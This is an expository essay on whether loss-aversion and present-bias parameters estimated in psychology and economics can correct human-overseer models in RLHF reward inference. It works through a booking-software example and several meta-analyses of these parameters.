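# Can Cognitive Bias Parameters Estimated in Psychology Be Used in Models of AI Overseers?

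## What a bias parameter is and how an AI would use one to learn from its overseers

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement. People who share a bias err in the same direction, so combining many of their judgements does not cancel the errors. Psychologists and behavioural economists have documented such errors since the 1970s and have published numerical estimates of the strength of some of them. The best known of these measures is the loss aversion coefficient, λ, which is how many times more heavily a person weighs a loss than an equal gain. At λ = 1, the person weighs them equally. Such numbers could help developers of AI systems, who train their systems partly on human judgements and therefore also on the errors in them. A developer who knew the size of an error could in principle correct for it.

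Overseers are the people who supply these judgements. They include raters who compare answers, judges, reviewers, and auditors who check an AI system's work. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual arrangement. A model performs a task, human judges say which output they prefer, and the developer uses those preferences as a training signal. The agenda lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic error. It also assumes that each output has a true quality that someone could in theory know, even if the rater cannot see it, so a rater can prefer the worse output.

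Suppose a small firm asks an AI system whether to replace its booking software. The system drafts two answers. Answer A recommends keeping the current software. Answer B recommends replacing it, and says the change is equally likely to save the firm 100 hours of work or add 60. A rater reads both and clicks on the one that seems better. From many such choices, a training program estimates a reward function, which scores every possible answer according to what the rater values. The developer then trains the system to produce answers with high scores. Estimating the reward function from these choices is called reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning when the data are demonstrations of a task instead of comparisons.

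### The Boltzmann model and where a bias enters it

Nobody can work back from a click to a score without assuming something about how scores lead to clicks. That assumption is the human model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define it as a function that takes a reward function and returns behaviour; reward inference runs the function backwards. The standard choice is the Boltzmann model, which Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, write for pairs of AI answers as follows (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method just described):

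P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the rater picks each answer half the time. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the rater picks the better answer. At β = 0 the rater picks at random, and at a very high β the rater almost never picks the worse answer.

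In the booking software example, suppose an hour lost matters to the rater as much as an hour saved. The change is then worth 20 hours (half of 100 minus half of 60), and leaving the software alone is worth zero. With β at 0.1 per hour, the model gives answer B a probability of logistic(2), or about 88%. A careless rater with β at 0.01 picks B about 55% of the time. The probability stays above 50% for any positive β, because noise makes the rater's choices less consistent without reversing the preference.

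A bias can. Let the rater have the same values and the same β of 0.1, but a loss aversion coefficient of 2.25. When the rater weighs the two answers, each hour in the bad outcome now counts 2.25 times, and the model becomes

P(B preferred to A) = logistic(β(½ × 100 − ½ × λ × 60)).

The bracket comes to −17.5 hours, and the probability of choosing B falls to about 15%. About six times out of seven, the rater rejects a change that is worth making by the rater's own values. Here λ is a bias parameter, a number in the human model that sets the strength of one systematic error. Other biases enter the model in other places. For example, the present-bias factor b multiplies the value of everything that does not happen immediately.

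A program that fits the plain Boltzmann model to this rater's clicks will give the change a negative reward, and more clicks from the same rater will only strengthen that estimate. Horter and colleagues object to the usual practice of using a single fixed β for this reason, since it treats every departure from the rater's values as random noise of uniform strength. Their example is the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken former philosophy student and say which is more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which cannot be more probable because everyone it describes also fits the first. A rater who makes this mistake every time is consistent, so a program whose only parameter for the rater's errors is β will treat the clicks like those of a highly rational person who values the wrong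 answer.

Laboratory researchers routinely put λ into a logistic choice rule. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Paradoxical Performance for Monetary Incentives*, for example, fits λ and a consistency parameter that serves as β to each participant's responses to 512 gambles. The equation an AI developer needs therefore already exists. But while the experimenter sets the stakes in dollars and estimates λ, the developer wants to take λ from another source and estimate how much the outcomes matter to the rater.

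### Effect sizes and parameters

Most published work on biases does not report bias parameters. A typical experiment reports an effect size, the measured difference between two conditions, often in standard deviations. An effect size is good evidence that a bias exists and fair evidence of how much it mattered in that experiment, but it does not specify which quantity in a human model to multiply, or by what number.

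The endowment effect is the tendency to ask more for a thing one owns than one would pay to get it. One familiar explanation is loss aversion. On this account, the seller counts the thing as a loss and the buyer counts it as a gain, so the gap between their prices reflects λ. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, measured the endowment effect and λ in the same 400 people. On average, participants wanted 1.73 times as much to sell a lottery ticket as they would pay to buy it, a clear endowment effect. But their choices among coin tosses with a gain of $6 and losses of $4 to $8 gave a mean λ of 0.91, slightly below the neutral value of 1. The correlation between the selling premium and λ was 0.16. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, found an endowment effect in most participants of their surveys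 of the US population, but no correlation with their measures of loss aversion. Estimating λ from the price gap would have attributed to these people a loss aversion that their choices between gambles do not support.

Conversely, behaviour can change while the fitted parameter stays the same. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, discuss experiments in which different groups saw different ranges of gains and losses. The fitted λ for the gambles that every group saw was the same across groups, but the share of those gambles that people accepted differed greatly. An AI that relied on the constant λ would have mispredicted these choices.

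Estimating a parameter from people's choices requires a formula, which contains other unknowns. Chapman and colleagues use the formula common to most studies of loss aversion. It comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. A gain of x is worth x^ρ, and a loss of the same amount is worth −λx^ρ. The exponent ρ describes curvature. When ρ is below 1, each additional dollar counts for less than the one before. A person may refuse a gamble because losses matter more to them than gains, or because they value large gains little more than moderate ones, and we cannot tell which from a single refusal. Chapman and colleagues therefore asked each participant a sequence of 20 questions, some with only gains, some with only losses and some with both, and fitted ρ and λ together.

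Zeif and Yechiam simplify the estimate by setting ρ to 1, which makes value linear, and dividing the gain by the smallest loss at which the person refuses. Someone who accepts an even chance of winning $100 or losing $25, but refuses when the loss is $50, gets a λ of 2. A rater who is exactly indifferent to an even chance of gaining 100 hours or losing 60 gets a λ of 1.67. If ρ is 0.5 instead, the same rater's λ is the square root of that, 1.29. The version of the theory also matters. According to *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, the behavioural definition of loss aversion that Kahneman and Tversky gave in 1979 matches loss aversion in the original theory, but not in the 1992 revision that most researchers now use. A developer who uses a published λ therefore also has to use the formula it came from.

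### Why behaviour alone does not separate values from errors

Leaving psychology out to avoid these complications is hard, because a program would then have to learn both people's values and their errors from a large amount of behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would put this down to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things take. But a program that can account only for short-sightedness might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake, and could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

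*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the difficulty is more than a shortage of data. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, which is a rule stating what the person does in every situation. It holds all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person whose policy is π if p(R) = π. The paper then generously assumes that the AI knows π completely, so it can already predict every action and has nothing left to learn by watching.

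Even so, every reward function remains possible, because a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy π will turn any reward function into π. An AI that cannot rule out any reward function cannot guard against serving the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the AI does, there is some reward function that fits the evidence and under which the AI's loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

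Results of this type usually give way once one adds a preference for simple explanations, and a planner that ignores its input does look like a cheat that Occam's razor ought to remove. The main part of the paper shows that it survives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any compatible pair yields the policy π as soon as one applies the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. They then build three absurd pairs out of π with hardly any additional code. In terms of the rater, they are these:

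- The rater wants nothing at all, and simply clicks in this pattern.
- The rater is perfectly rational, and wants exactly these clicks for their own sake.
- The rater is perfectly irrational, hates every one of these clicks, and makes them all the same.

Each pair predicts the rater's behaviour without error, and its complexity is within a small constant of that of the simplest possible explanation. Searching for the simplest explanation of the rater's behaviour therefore doesn't rule these pairs out.

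More importantly for safety, simplicity also fails to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Suppose every sign in the true reward function is reversed, and the true planner is modified to reverse the signs back before it plans. The behaviour is identical, and the description is at most a few characters longer. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. Alice may want to win the money and be judging by the cards. Or she may want to lose to Bob to flatter him, and be judging by his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are negatives of each other, and both fit the call.

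The proofs hold only for programming languages in which the few operations needed, such as reversing a sign or picking a maximum, are short to write. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the shortest program, but only by already knowing the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, which would mean that a preference for simplicity works against it. Part of their argument is that an accurate description of human error needs many numbers. They ask, for example, why anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant figure on a later estimate, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and whether anyone can measure it for a single person rather than a sample.

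On their account, the missing piece is a normative assumption, which is a statement about what people value or what counts as a mistake that does not come from the behaviour itself. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and largely agree on them. Researchers have tried weak ones, such as that people are nearly rational, and let a program learn the rest from data. An imported bias parameter is a much stronger assumption, and a convenient one, because it specifies the error, where it enters the formula, and how strong it is before the AI has observed any behaviour. After their own attempts at learning biases, Shah and colleagues recommend a middle way that keeps some use of known human biases. Economists have long imported parameter values. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, note that much of the literature takes its prospect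 theory parameters from earlier studies or estimates only some of them. Imported values now also appear in research on language models. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a loss aversion benchmark of 2.25, with a range of 2.00 to 2.50.

Using a laboratory estimate of λ to measure bias still requires the normative assumption. Chapman and colleagues state that in their main estimates λ captures every difference in how a participant values gains and losses. If losing $12 would leave a participant short for the rent, the participant has good reason to fear the loss, and λ includes the effect of that reason along with any error. Calling all of λ a bias assumes that a dollar lost really matters exactly as much as a dollar won. That is plausible for small stakes, but a rater who judges AI answers about medicines or bridges may, on reflection, defend giving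 some extra weight to harm.

### One overseer and four published values

The booking software shows what hangs on the choice of number. Suppose the rater is exactly indifferent between the two answers, and so picks each half the time. In the Boltzmann model that happens only when the two felt values are equal, whatever β is, so the rater's consistency drops out of the calculation. Let an hour saved count as 1, and let w be the true weight of an hour lost, the weight that the rater would endorse and that the AI ought to serve. The rater feels each lost hour as λw. With linear values, indifference means that

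½ × 100 = ½ × λ × w × 60, and so λw = 100/60 = 1.67.

From the clicks, the AI can learn only the product of λ and w. More comparisons of the same type would make the estimate of 1.67 more precise, but they would not separate λ from w, because every pair with this product gives the same probabilities for every gamble in hours. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. To find w, the AI has to divide the product by a value of λ from another source.

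Four published estimates of loss aversion are 2.25, from Tversky and Kahneman in 1992; 1.955, the mean in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*; 1.31, from a smaller meta-analysis that Zeif and Yechiam cite; and 1.07.

| λ assumed | Weight w of an hour lost | Largest loss the AI would risk for an even chance of saving 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.74 | 135 hours |
| 1.955 | 0.85 | 117 hours |
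| 1.31 | 1.27 | 79 hours |
| 1.07 | 1.56 | 64 hours |

The AI concludes that an hour lost matters less to the firm than an hour saved if it assumes a λ above 1.67, and more if it assumes a λ below that. The last column, 100 divided by w, gives the largest loss in hours that the AI would accept for an equal chance of saving 100. An AI that assumes 2.25 would recommend a change that is as likely to lose the firm 130 hours as to save it 100, although such changes lose time on average and the rater rejected any that risked losing more than 60. An AI that assumes 1.07 would stay close to the rater's choices. If the rater's caution was a mistake, this AI would pass up changes that the firm ought to make.

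In this example, an error of a tenth in λ produces an error of only about a tenth in w. But Skalse and Abate proved that, in tasks with many successive decisions, a slight misspecification (a mismatch between the assumed human model and how people behave) can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

### Direction, form and size

Using a finding in a setting where nobody has estimated it relies on transfer, and a bias can transfer to AI overseers at three levels. At the lowest level, only the bias's direction transfers. Overseers, like participants in experiments, weigh losses more than gains, so λ is above 1. For the booking software, this means w must be below 1.67. The developer learns the direction of the error in the rater's clicks but not its size. If a particular overseer's bias does not run in that direction, correcting for it makes the AI's model of that person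 less accurate.

The form of a bias is its mathematical shape. In the calculation above, loss aversion was one constant that multiplies every loss, whether six hours or six hundred. If that shape holds for overseers, a developer doesn't need the published number and could instead measure λ in each overseer, using small stakes whose true value is undisputed, then apply the result to harder questions. If the shape is wrong, no single value of λ is right, because a value that fits stakes of one size will be wrong for stakes of another. Zeif and Yechiam dispute this form, arguing that λ rises with the amount at stake.

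Size is the most demanding level, and a developer needs it to correct judgements without measuring anything. The number itself must hold for people, tasks and stakes that the original experiments did not cover. The form must hold too, because a multiplier has no meaning outside its formula. How exact the number must be depends on the decision. For a change that may save 100 hours or lose 30, all four published values lead to the same recommendation. If the possible loss is 90 hours instead, the two higher values lead to a recommendation for the change and the two lower ones to a recommendation against it.

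## The loss aversion coefficient

The oldest of the four published values of λ, 2.25, is the median for 25 graduate students at elite universities on the US west coast. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who published it in 1992, had the students choose between lotteries in three sessions, with no real money at stake. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* notes that they reported neither a mean nor any measure of how much the students differed. Economists nevertheless adopted 2.25 as the usual value in simulations of financial markets. Nicholas Barberis, who had used it in several such papers, wrote with two coauthors in 2020 that it would be prudent to rely on a wide range of studies instead of one.

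### Prospect theory's value function

The prospect theory formula given earlier has a single exponent, ρ, for curvature. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version has two, α for gains and β for losses, so the value v of an outcome x is:

v(x) = x^α if x is zero or a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β if x is a loss

Here x is a change from a reference point, which is usually what the person has now. Expectations can move the reference point. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, give the example of someone who expects a bonus of €100 but receives €10, and may feel this as a loss of €90. The 1992 estimate for both exponents was 0.88. With these numbers, a gain of €100 adds 58 units of value and a loss of €100 takes away 129. A person described by these numbers would turn down an even chance of winning €200 or losing €100, and would accept only if the possible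 gain were at least about €250.

Prospect theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight. In the 1979 version, gains and losses share one weighting function, so the weights cancel in any bet on a fair coin. The 1992 version allows two functions, w⁺ for gains and w⁻ for losses. For someone who is indifferent to an even chance of winning x or losing y, it gives

λ = [w⁺(½) / w⁻(½)] × [x^α / y^β].

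The simplest way to estimate λ is to divide the gain by the loss, which assumes that the first bracket and both exponents equal 1. Any method needs bets that mix gains with losses, because in a choice between pure losses λ multiplies both sides and cancels.

If α and β differ, λ also depends on the unit of money. For example, if α is 0.8, β is 0.9 and λ is 2.25 with amounts in dollars, the same preferences have a λ of 1.42 with amounts in cents. Tversky and Kahneman's equal exponents avoid this problem. Of the 302 estimates in Brown and colleagues' data that use this power formula, 190 also assume equal exponents. A developer who borrows one of the other 112, and measures outcomes in hours or lines of code, cannot tell which unit the published λ corresponds to.

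### Four meta-analyses

For their meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, Brown and colleagues searched a citation database in 2017, asked other economists for further papers, and kept every paper that estimated λ from data. They left out papers that measured a gap between buying and selling prices but did not aim to estimate λ from it. Most of the data came from laboratory and field experiments, but some came from stock prices, television game shows or transport surveys, and one study tested capuchin monkeys. The raw estimates range from 0.04 to 23.46, and about 94% are above 1.

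The other three meta-analyses are narrower. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) looked only at how consumers choose between brands. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, whose analysis first appeared in 2018, included only published experiments on bets that mix gains with losses, and only if they could obtain the raw data. They fitted one version of prospect theory to all the data instead of accepting each paper's own λ. According to Zeif and Yechiam, only six of the 19 resulting estimates showed significant loss aversion.

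The most recent of the four, Yechiam and Zeif's *Loss aversion is not robust* (2025), reanalyzes the data Brown and colleagues collected. Its main result, as reported in Yechiam and Tarabeih's *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026), is that λ averaged 1.07, not significantly different from 1, when lotteries with gains and losses of equal size were presented in no particular order.

| Meta-analysis | What it covers | Amount of data | Average λ |
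|---|---|---|---|
| Neumann and Böckenholt | Consumers' choices between brands | 109 estimates from 33 studies | 1.49, or 1.73 after allowing for differences between studies |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | Published experiments on mixed bets with raw data | 19 estimates from 17 articles | 1.31 |
| Brown and colleagues | Any paper that estimates λ from data | 607 estimates from 150 articles | 1.955 |
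| Yechiam and Zeif | Equal-sized, unordered gains and losses | Part of Brown and colleagues' data | 1.07 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of average. Researchers who estimate λ for each participant can report the mean or the median, and a few people with very high values pull the mean up. In the 85 cases where a paper gives both, the means average 3.47 and the medians 1.71. When Brown and colleagues pooled each type separately, they got 2.395 for means and 1.728 for medians. The median figure is the better guess for a typical overseer. However, their headline value of 1.955 combines both types with a third, in which researchers fit one λ to a whole group.

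Selective publication could also inflate the average, since a λ close to 1 makes a less interesting paper. Brown and colleagues found estimates about 0.25 lower in unpublished papers, though there were so few of these that the difference could be due to chance. They also argue that the true value cannot be below roughly 1.7, the average for unpublished work, because it must lie between the published and unpublished results. That argument doesn't account for experiments that researchers abandoned before circulating a paper. Neither the choice of average nor the unpublished papers can bring λ down from 1.955 to 1.07, so we have to look at the bets themselves to explain the gap.

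### The dispute over small stakes

According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), Kahneman regarded loss aversion as probably his and Tversky's most useful contribution to the study of decisions. David Gal has called it a fallacy on the part of researchers. A 2013 review by Yechiam and Hochman covered experiments in which people could win or lose the same amount with equal chance. By Lejarraga and Hertwig's account, only four of 24 studies reported loss-averse choices. This fits poorly with a literature in which 94% of estimates of λ are above 1, unless the usual method of estimation raises them.

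In Walasek and Stewart's experiments, participants looked loss averse when gains went up to $40 and losses only up to $20, but not when gains and losses covered the same range. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe this effect of the range as small but robust. One explanation is that people judge an amount by its rank among the amounts they have recently seen. In the first case, a $20 loss is the largest loss while a $20 gain is only middling, so the loss weighs more.

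The largest recent study on the other side is *Moderating Loss Aversion*, by Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020). It covered 17,720 people in five samples, one of 360 recent car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and four of US households. Mrkva and colleagues wanted to answer critics who had objected that most experiments use students, for whom the stakes may be large enough to justify ordinary caution. The new samples included more than 3,000 millionaires, and the car buyers' stakes were tiny. Each car buyer saw a list of coin tosses that would win €6 or lose an amount from €2 to €7, and accepted or rejected each one. Like Zeif and Yechiam after them, Mrkva and colleagues calculated λ by dividing the gain by the smallest loss that the person refused. People at every level of knowledge and experience were loss averse on average, and in most of the samples the mean λ was even above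 2.25.

Zeif and Yechiam reran the task online and at first got a similar result. Only 23% of participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. They then changed the features of the list that they suspected, and λ fell each time:

| Version of the $6 task | Mean λ |
|---|---|
| Losses of $2 to $7 in rising order; accept or reject | 1.59 |
| The same bets in random order | 1.32 |
| Losses of $4 to $8 in random order; accept or reject | 1.00 |
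| The same bets, as a choice between the bet and getting zero | 0.84 |
| The same choice, with real money | 0.64 |

The first change removed the rising order. A rising order may lead people to treat the list as a multiple-choice question and look for the single best bet. The second made the losses symmetric around the gain. The third replaced "accept" and "reject", because rejecting a bet leaves things as they are and some people simply prefer that. Across five experiments with symmetric bets in random order and 2,001 participants in total, Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for amounts up to $20. The steps in the table come from three separate experiments, so differences between samples may explain part of the decline.

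An asymmetric list can also make careless answers look like loss aversion. In another of Mrkva and colleagues' tasks, an investment could gain $100 or lose between $10 and $100. Zeif and Yechiam calculate that people who stop accepting at a random point on that list would have an average λ of 3.47. They count anyone who accepts every investment as having a λ of zero. By the same method, random stopping gives about 1.37 on the €6 list and 0.88 on the symmetric one.

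The symmetric list therefore has a slight bias in the opposite direction. Its smallest loss is $4, which caps scores at 6/4, or 1.5, so a person who weighs losses three times as heavily as gains is recorded as 1.5. This means that the means in the table are not strictly comparable. The acceptance rates for the even $6 bet are comparable, and they show the same pattern, with 23% accepting it on the original list and 51% on the symmetric one. Even on the original list, 53% accepted the bet when it was the first one they saw, so the other bets on the list seem to have made it unattractive.

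The real-money version is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants could lose only from the $8 that the experimenters had just credited to them, and they may not have thought of that money as their own. People may take more risks with a windfall than with their savings. The same objection applies to *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2025), in which 80% of 400 people accepted an even bet that would add to or take away a bonus of around 50 cents.

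Mrkva and colleagues had already argued against the status quo explanation before Zeif and Yechiam tested it. If people dislike losses because they are attached to what they have, experienced owners and drivers should be more attached and so more loss averse. Mrkva and colleagues found that people with more experience were less loss averse. They suggest this is because people who know little about a product work out their preferences on the spot and think first about what they might lose. Buyers who knew more about fuel economy, for instance, were less loss averse about fuel economy but not about comfort. If they are right, a preference for the status quo is not the main cause of loss aversion, which is compatible with the modest effect of the accept-or-reject wording in Zeif and Yechiam's results.

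Mrkva and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.55 between λ for risky bets and the endowment effect, and took it as a sign that loss aversion underlies both. Zeif and Yechiam reply that both measures used lists in rising order, so people who looked for the best bargain on one list would also do so on the other. The correlation was much smaller when the bets were in random order.

If knowledge and age reliably changed λ, a developer could adjust a published value to fit a particular overseer. Mrkva and colleagues found that older people were more loss averse in all five of their samples. In Zeif and Yechiam's rerun of the original tasks, λ had no correlation with age or education. With symmetric bets, a weak correlation with age (0.11) appeared in the $100 task but not in the $6 task. FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, rates the outcome as mixed.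 That seems fair, since the rerun reproduced average loss aversion but not the differences between people that a developer would use.

### Whether one multiplier fits all stakes

Both sides have found more loss aversion at higher stakes. In Zeif and Yechiam's experiments, 64% of participants accepted an even bet on $10, 50% on $20, 34.5% on $40 and 33.5% on $100. Mean λ was 1.16 for losses averaging $40, and 1.54 across the experiments with losses averaging $100. Zeif and Yechiam conclude that λ falls to 1 or below at low stakes.

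The acceptance rates support this up to $40. Between $40 and $100 they hardly change, and the higher λ may partly reflect the longer list. The smallest loss on the $40 list was $20, so λ could not exceed 2, while the $100 list allowed values up to 4. The $10 and $20 bets also appeared among larger ones, which would have made the small losses look smaller if people judge amounts by rank.

People can become more cautious as the stakes grow without being loss averse. In expected utility theory, people care about their total wealth, and each extra euro matters a little less than the one before. Lejarraga and Hertwig give an example in which utility is the square root of wealth. For someone with €1,000, losing €100 matters 1.05 times as much as gaining €100. For someone with only €100, it matters 2.4 times as much. The same bet can therefore produce different values of λ for a rich person and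 a poor person with the same utility function.

But this can explain only a small part of the result at $100. A person with that utility function who is indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of winning $100 or losing $65 (λ = 1.54) would have to own less than $100 in total, and few participants can have been that poor. People therefore do seem to give losses some extra weight at larger stakes, which is consistent with prospect theory, but a single multiplier fits Zeif and Yechiam's results for $6 and $100 badly.

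The title of *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* contradicts that conclusion. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, which more data alone will not settle. Zeif and Yechiam assume that decision weights cancel in a coin toss, but in the 1992 theory people may refuse an even bet because of the weights rather than λ. In *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) pooled 812 estimates of prospect theory's parameters from 166 papers. The average results agree with the theory's claim that people become less sensitive to each further increase in an amount, but the results differ systematically between procedures that ought to give the same answer.

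The stakes for an AI overseer are hard to define. A rater who compares two answers about booking software stands to lose nothing personally, while the firm may lose many hours. We can't tell from these experiments whether such a rater behaves like someone betting $6 or someone betting $100.

### The range to expect in a new setting

Suppose a developer sets aside the critics' objections and trusts the average from Brown and colleagues, who give a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This narrow interval describes uncertainty about the average of the whole literature. It would keep shrinking as more papers came out, even if their results continued to disagree as much as they do now. A developer who applies λ to a new group of people and a new task needs to know instead how far a single new result is likely to be from the average.

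The meta-analysis uses a statistical model with three levels. Each reported estimate differs from the true value for that measurement because of sampling error. The true values within a paper vary around the paper's average, and these averages vary around the overall mean in a log-normal distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side. Brown and colleagues estimate the standard deviation between papers at 0.743, with an interval from 0.604 to 0.904. This standard deviation measures heterogeneity, which is real variation that larger samples would not remove.

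If papers' average λ follows a log-normal distribution with a mean of 1.955 and a standard deviation of 0.743, 95% of new papers would have an average between about 0.89 and 3.75. Only about 15% would fall inside the interval for the mean. About 5% would have an average below 1, so this evidence makes it fairly safe to assume the direction of the bias for a new group, but not its size. The range would be slightly wider if the calculation allowed for uncertainty in the mean and standard deviation.

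In the 2021 version of the meta-analysis, differences in study design, such as the type of participants, the reward and the method, explained 14.4% of the variance between estimates. Knowing these features of the new setting would therefore narrow the standard deviation by only about 7%. But Brown and colleagues did not code the size of the stakes or whether gains and losses covered the same range. The critics consider these features decisive, so the small figure does not show that the variation is unpredictable. In brand choice, the narrower field that Neumann and Böckenholt studied, study features explained nearly all of the variance. Similar studies of people who judge AI answers might predict λ for a new group of raters much better than the general literature does.

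Individual overseers will vary more than the range from 0.89 to 3.75 suggests, because that range is for the averages of papers, and most papers average over many people. Brown and colleagues suggest that later studies use their estimate as a starting point and update it with new data. Without such data, the AI's choices could differ widely depending on the λ used. For the rater who was indifferent between the two answers about booking software, a λ of 0.89 would lead the AI to risk at most 53 hours for an even chance of saving 100, and a λ of 3.75 would lead it to risk up to 225. About two in five new papers would give a λ below 1.67, which would lead the AI to treat an hour lost as more important than an hour saved.

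## Present bias and the weight given to rare events

Checking an AI system's answer takes effort now. Any benefit comes later, and often there is none, because most answers would have been acceptable without the check. A developer who models an overseer therefore needs to know how heavily the overseer discounts later benefits and how much weight the overseer gives to unlikely failures. Psychologists and economists have published parameters for both. The present-bias factor b measures the first, and an exponent usually called γ measures how far people's choices depart from the stated odds. Both parameters depend on the task. Estimates of b differ between choices about money and choices about work, and people may give rare events too much or too little weight, depending on how they learned about them.

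### Quasi-hyperbolic discounting

In the standard economic model, each period of delay multiplies the value of an outcome by the same factor, δ. Outcomes now, one period away and two periods away get weights of 1, δ and δ². Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds a further discount on everything that is not immediate, so the weights become

1, bδ, bδ², bδ³, and so on.

If b is 1, this is the standard model again. If b is below 1, the person is present biased.

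Suppose a reviewer can either spend 60 minutes checking a piece of AI-written code today or let it pass and spend 66 minutes repairing it next week. Let δ be 1 per week and b be 0.88. Today the check counts as 60 minutes and the repair as 0.88 × 66, or about 58, so the reviewer lets the code pass. A week earlier, both jobs would have been in the future and would have counted as about 53 and 58 minutes, so the reviewer would have planned to do the check. This reversal cannot happen with a constant discount rate, because moving both jobs by a week multiplies both discounted times by the same factor. An AI that sees only today's choice and assumes that b is 1 would conclude that the reviewer prefers 66 minutes of repairs to 60 minutes of checking.

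### Money and effort

Most experiments on present bias use money, which measures it poorly. People need not spend a payment on the day they receive it, they can borrow against a later one, and they may doubt that the experimenter will pay them in a month. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, avoided these problems by measuring the present-bias parameter b with work, and then measured it with money in the same people.

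Their participants came from a subject pool at the University of California, Berkeley, and the main analysis covers 80 of them. They did tedious tasks, transcribing blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, at a little under a minute per task. In the first week, participants divided tasks between the second and third weeks at several exchange rates. In the second week, they divided them again, with part of the work now due at once. Each participant then had to carry out one of these divisions, chosen by lottery. Everyone who finished received the same $100 in the seventh week, so the choices affected only how much work people did and when.

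Participants assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier date when they chose in advance, and 24.1 when that date arrived. The corresponding b was 0.888. For money, which the experimenters paid immediately in cash, b was 0.974, or 0.988 in the choices with a three-week delay. The difference in b between money and work was statistically significant.

The individual results are discouraging for anyone hoping to adjust a model to a particular overseer. Across the 75 people with both measures, the correlation between b for money and b for work was −0.05. It rose to 0.24 when Augenblick and colleagues used data from the whole experiment and classified people only as present biased or not. About 29% of participants showed the opposite bias for work, choosing to do more of it once it was immediate. Some of these results may be noise, since each estimate rests on a few choices, but a developer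 who applied 0.888 to everyone would make the model worse for participants whose opposite bias is real.

The experiment also bears on whether present bias is an error. Halfway through, participants could raise the chance that their earlier plan would count instead of their later revision. When this was free, 59% chose it, mostly people whose revisions had been present biased. People who choose to be bound by an earlier plan apparently regard the later choice as the mistake. Such normative evidence is missing for loss aversion. It is weak evidence, though, because 91% preferred to stay flexible when being bound cost 25 cents.

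These participants divided an amount between two dates, which is called the Convex Time Budget method. Imai, Rutter and Camerer's *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (2019) pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles that used this method and found an overall average of about 0.95. Cheung, Tymula and Wang's *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021) accepted any method and found 81 estimates in 62 papers, with much lower averages. Their 2025 update, *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, covers 86 studies.

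| Source | b for money | b for other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and colleagues | 0.974 | 0.888 (work) |
| Imai and colleagues | 0.976 | 0.880 (work) |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2021 | 0.82 | 0.66 (food, work, health) |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025, corrected for selective reporting | 0.938 | 0.750 (work and other non-monetary rewards) |

In every row, people are more present biased about other rewards than about money, but the size of the difference varies between rows. The rows are not independent, because the later data include the first experiment. Part of the change between 2021 and 2025 comes from the correction for selective reporting, which had already raised the 2021 figure for money from 0.82 to 0.87. Even so, the 95% intervals around the two corrected figures, 0.82 to 0.92 and 0.905 to 0.972, barely overlap.

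An overseer's work is more like the transcription tasks than a choice between payments, so the estimates of b for work are the natural ones to borrow. Imai and colleagues had only 24 of these, from nine studies, and saw signs that researchers had underreported results near 1. Their three methods of correcting for this gave 0.90, 0.93 and 0.99, the last of which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias. Cheung and colleagues found that b for work lies between b for money and b for rewards such as real consumption, so their estimate of 0.750 is probably too low for an overseer.

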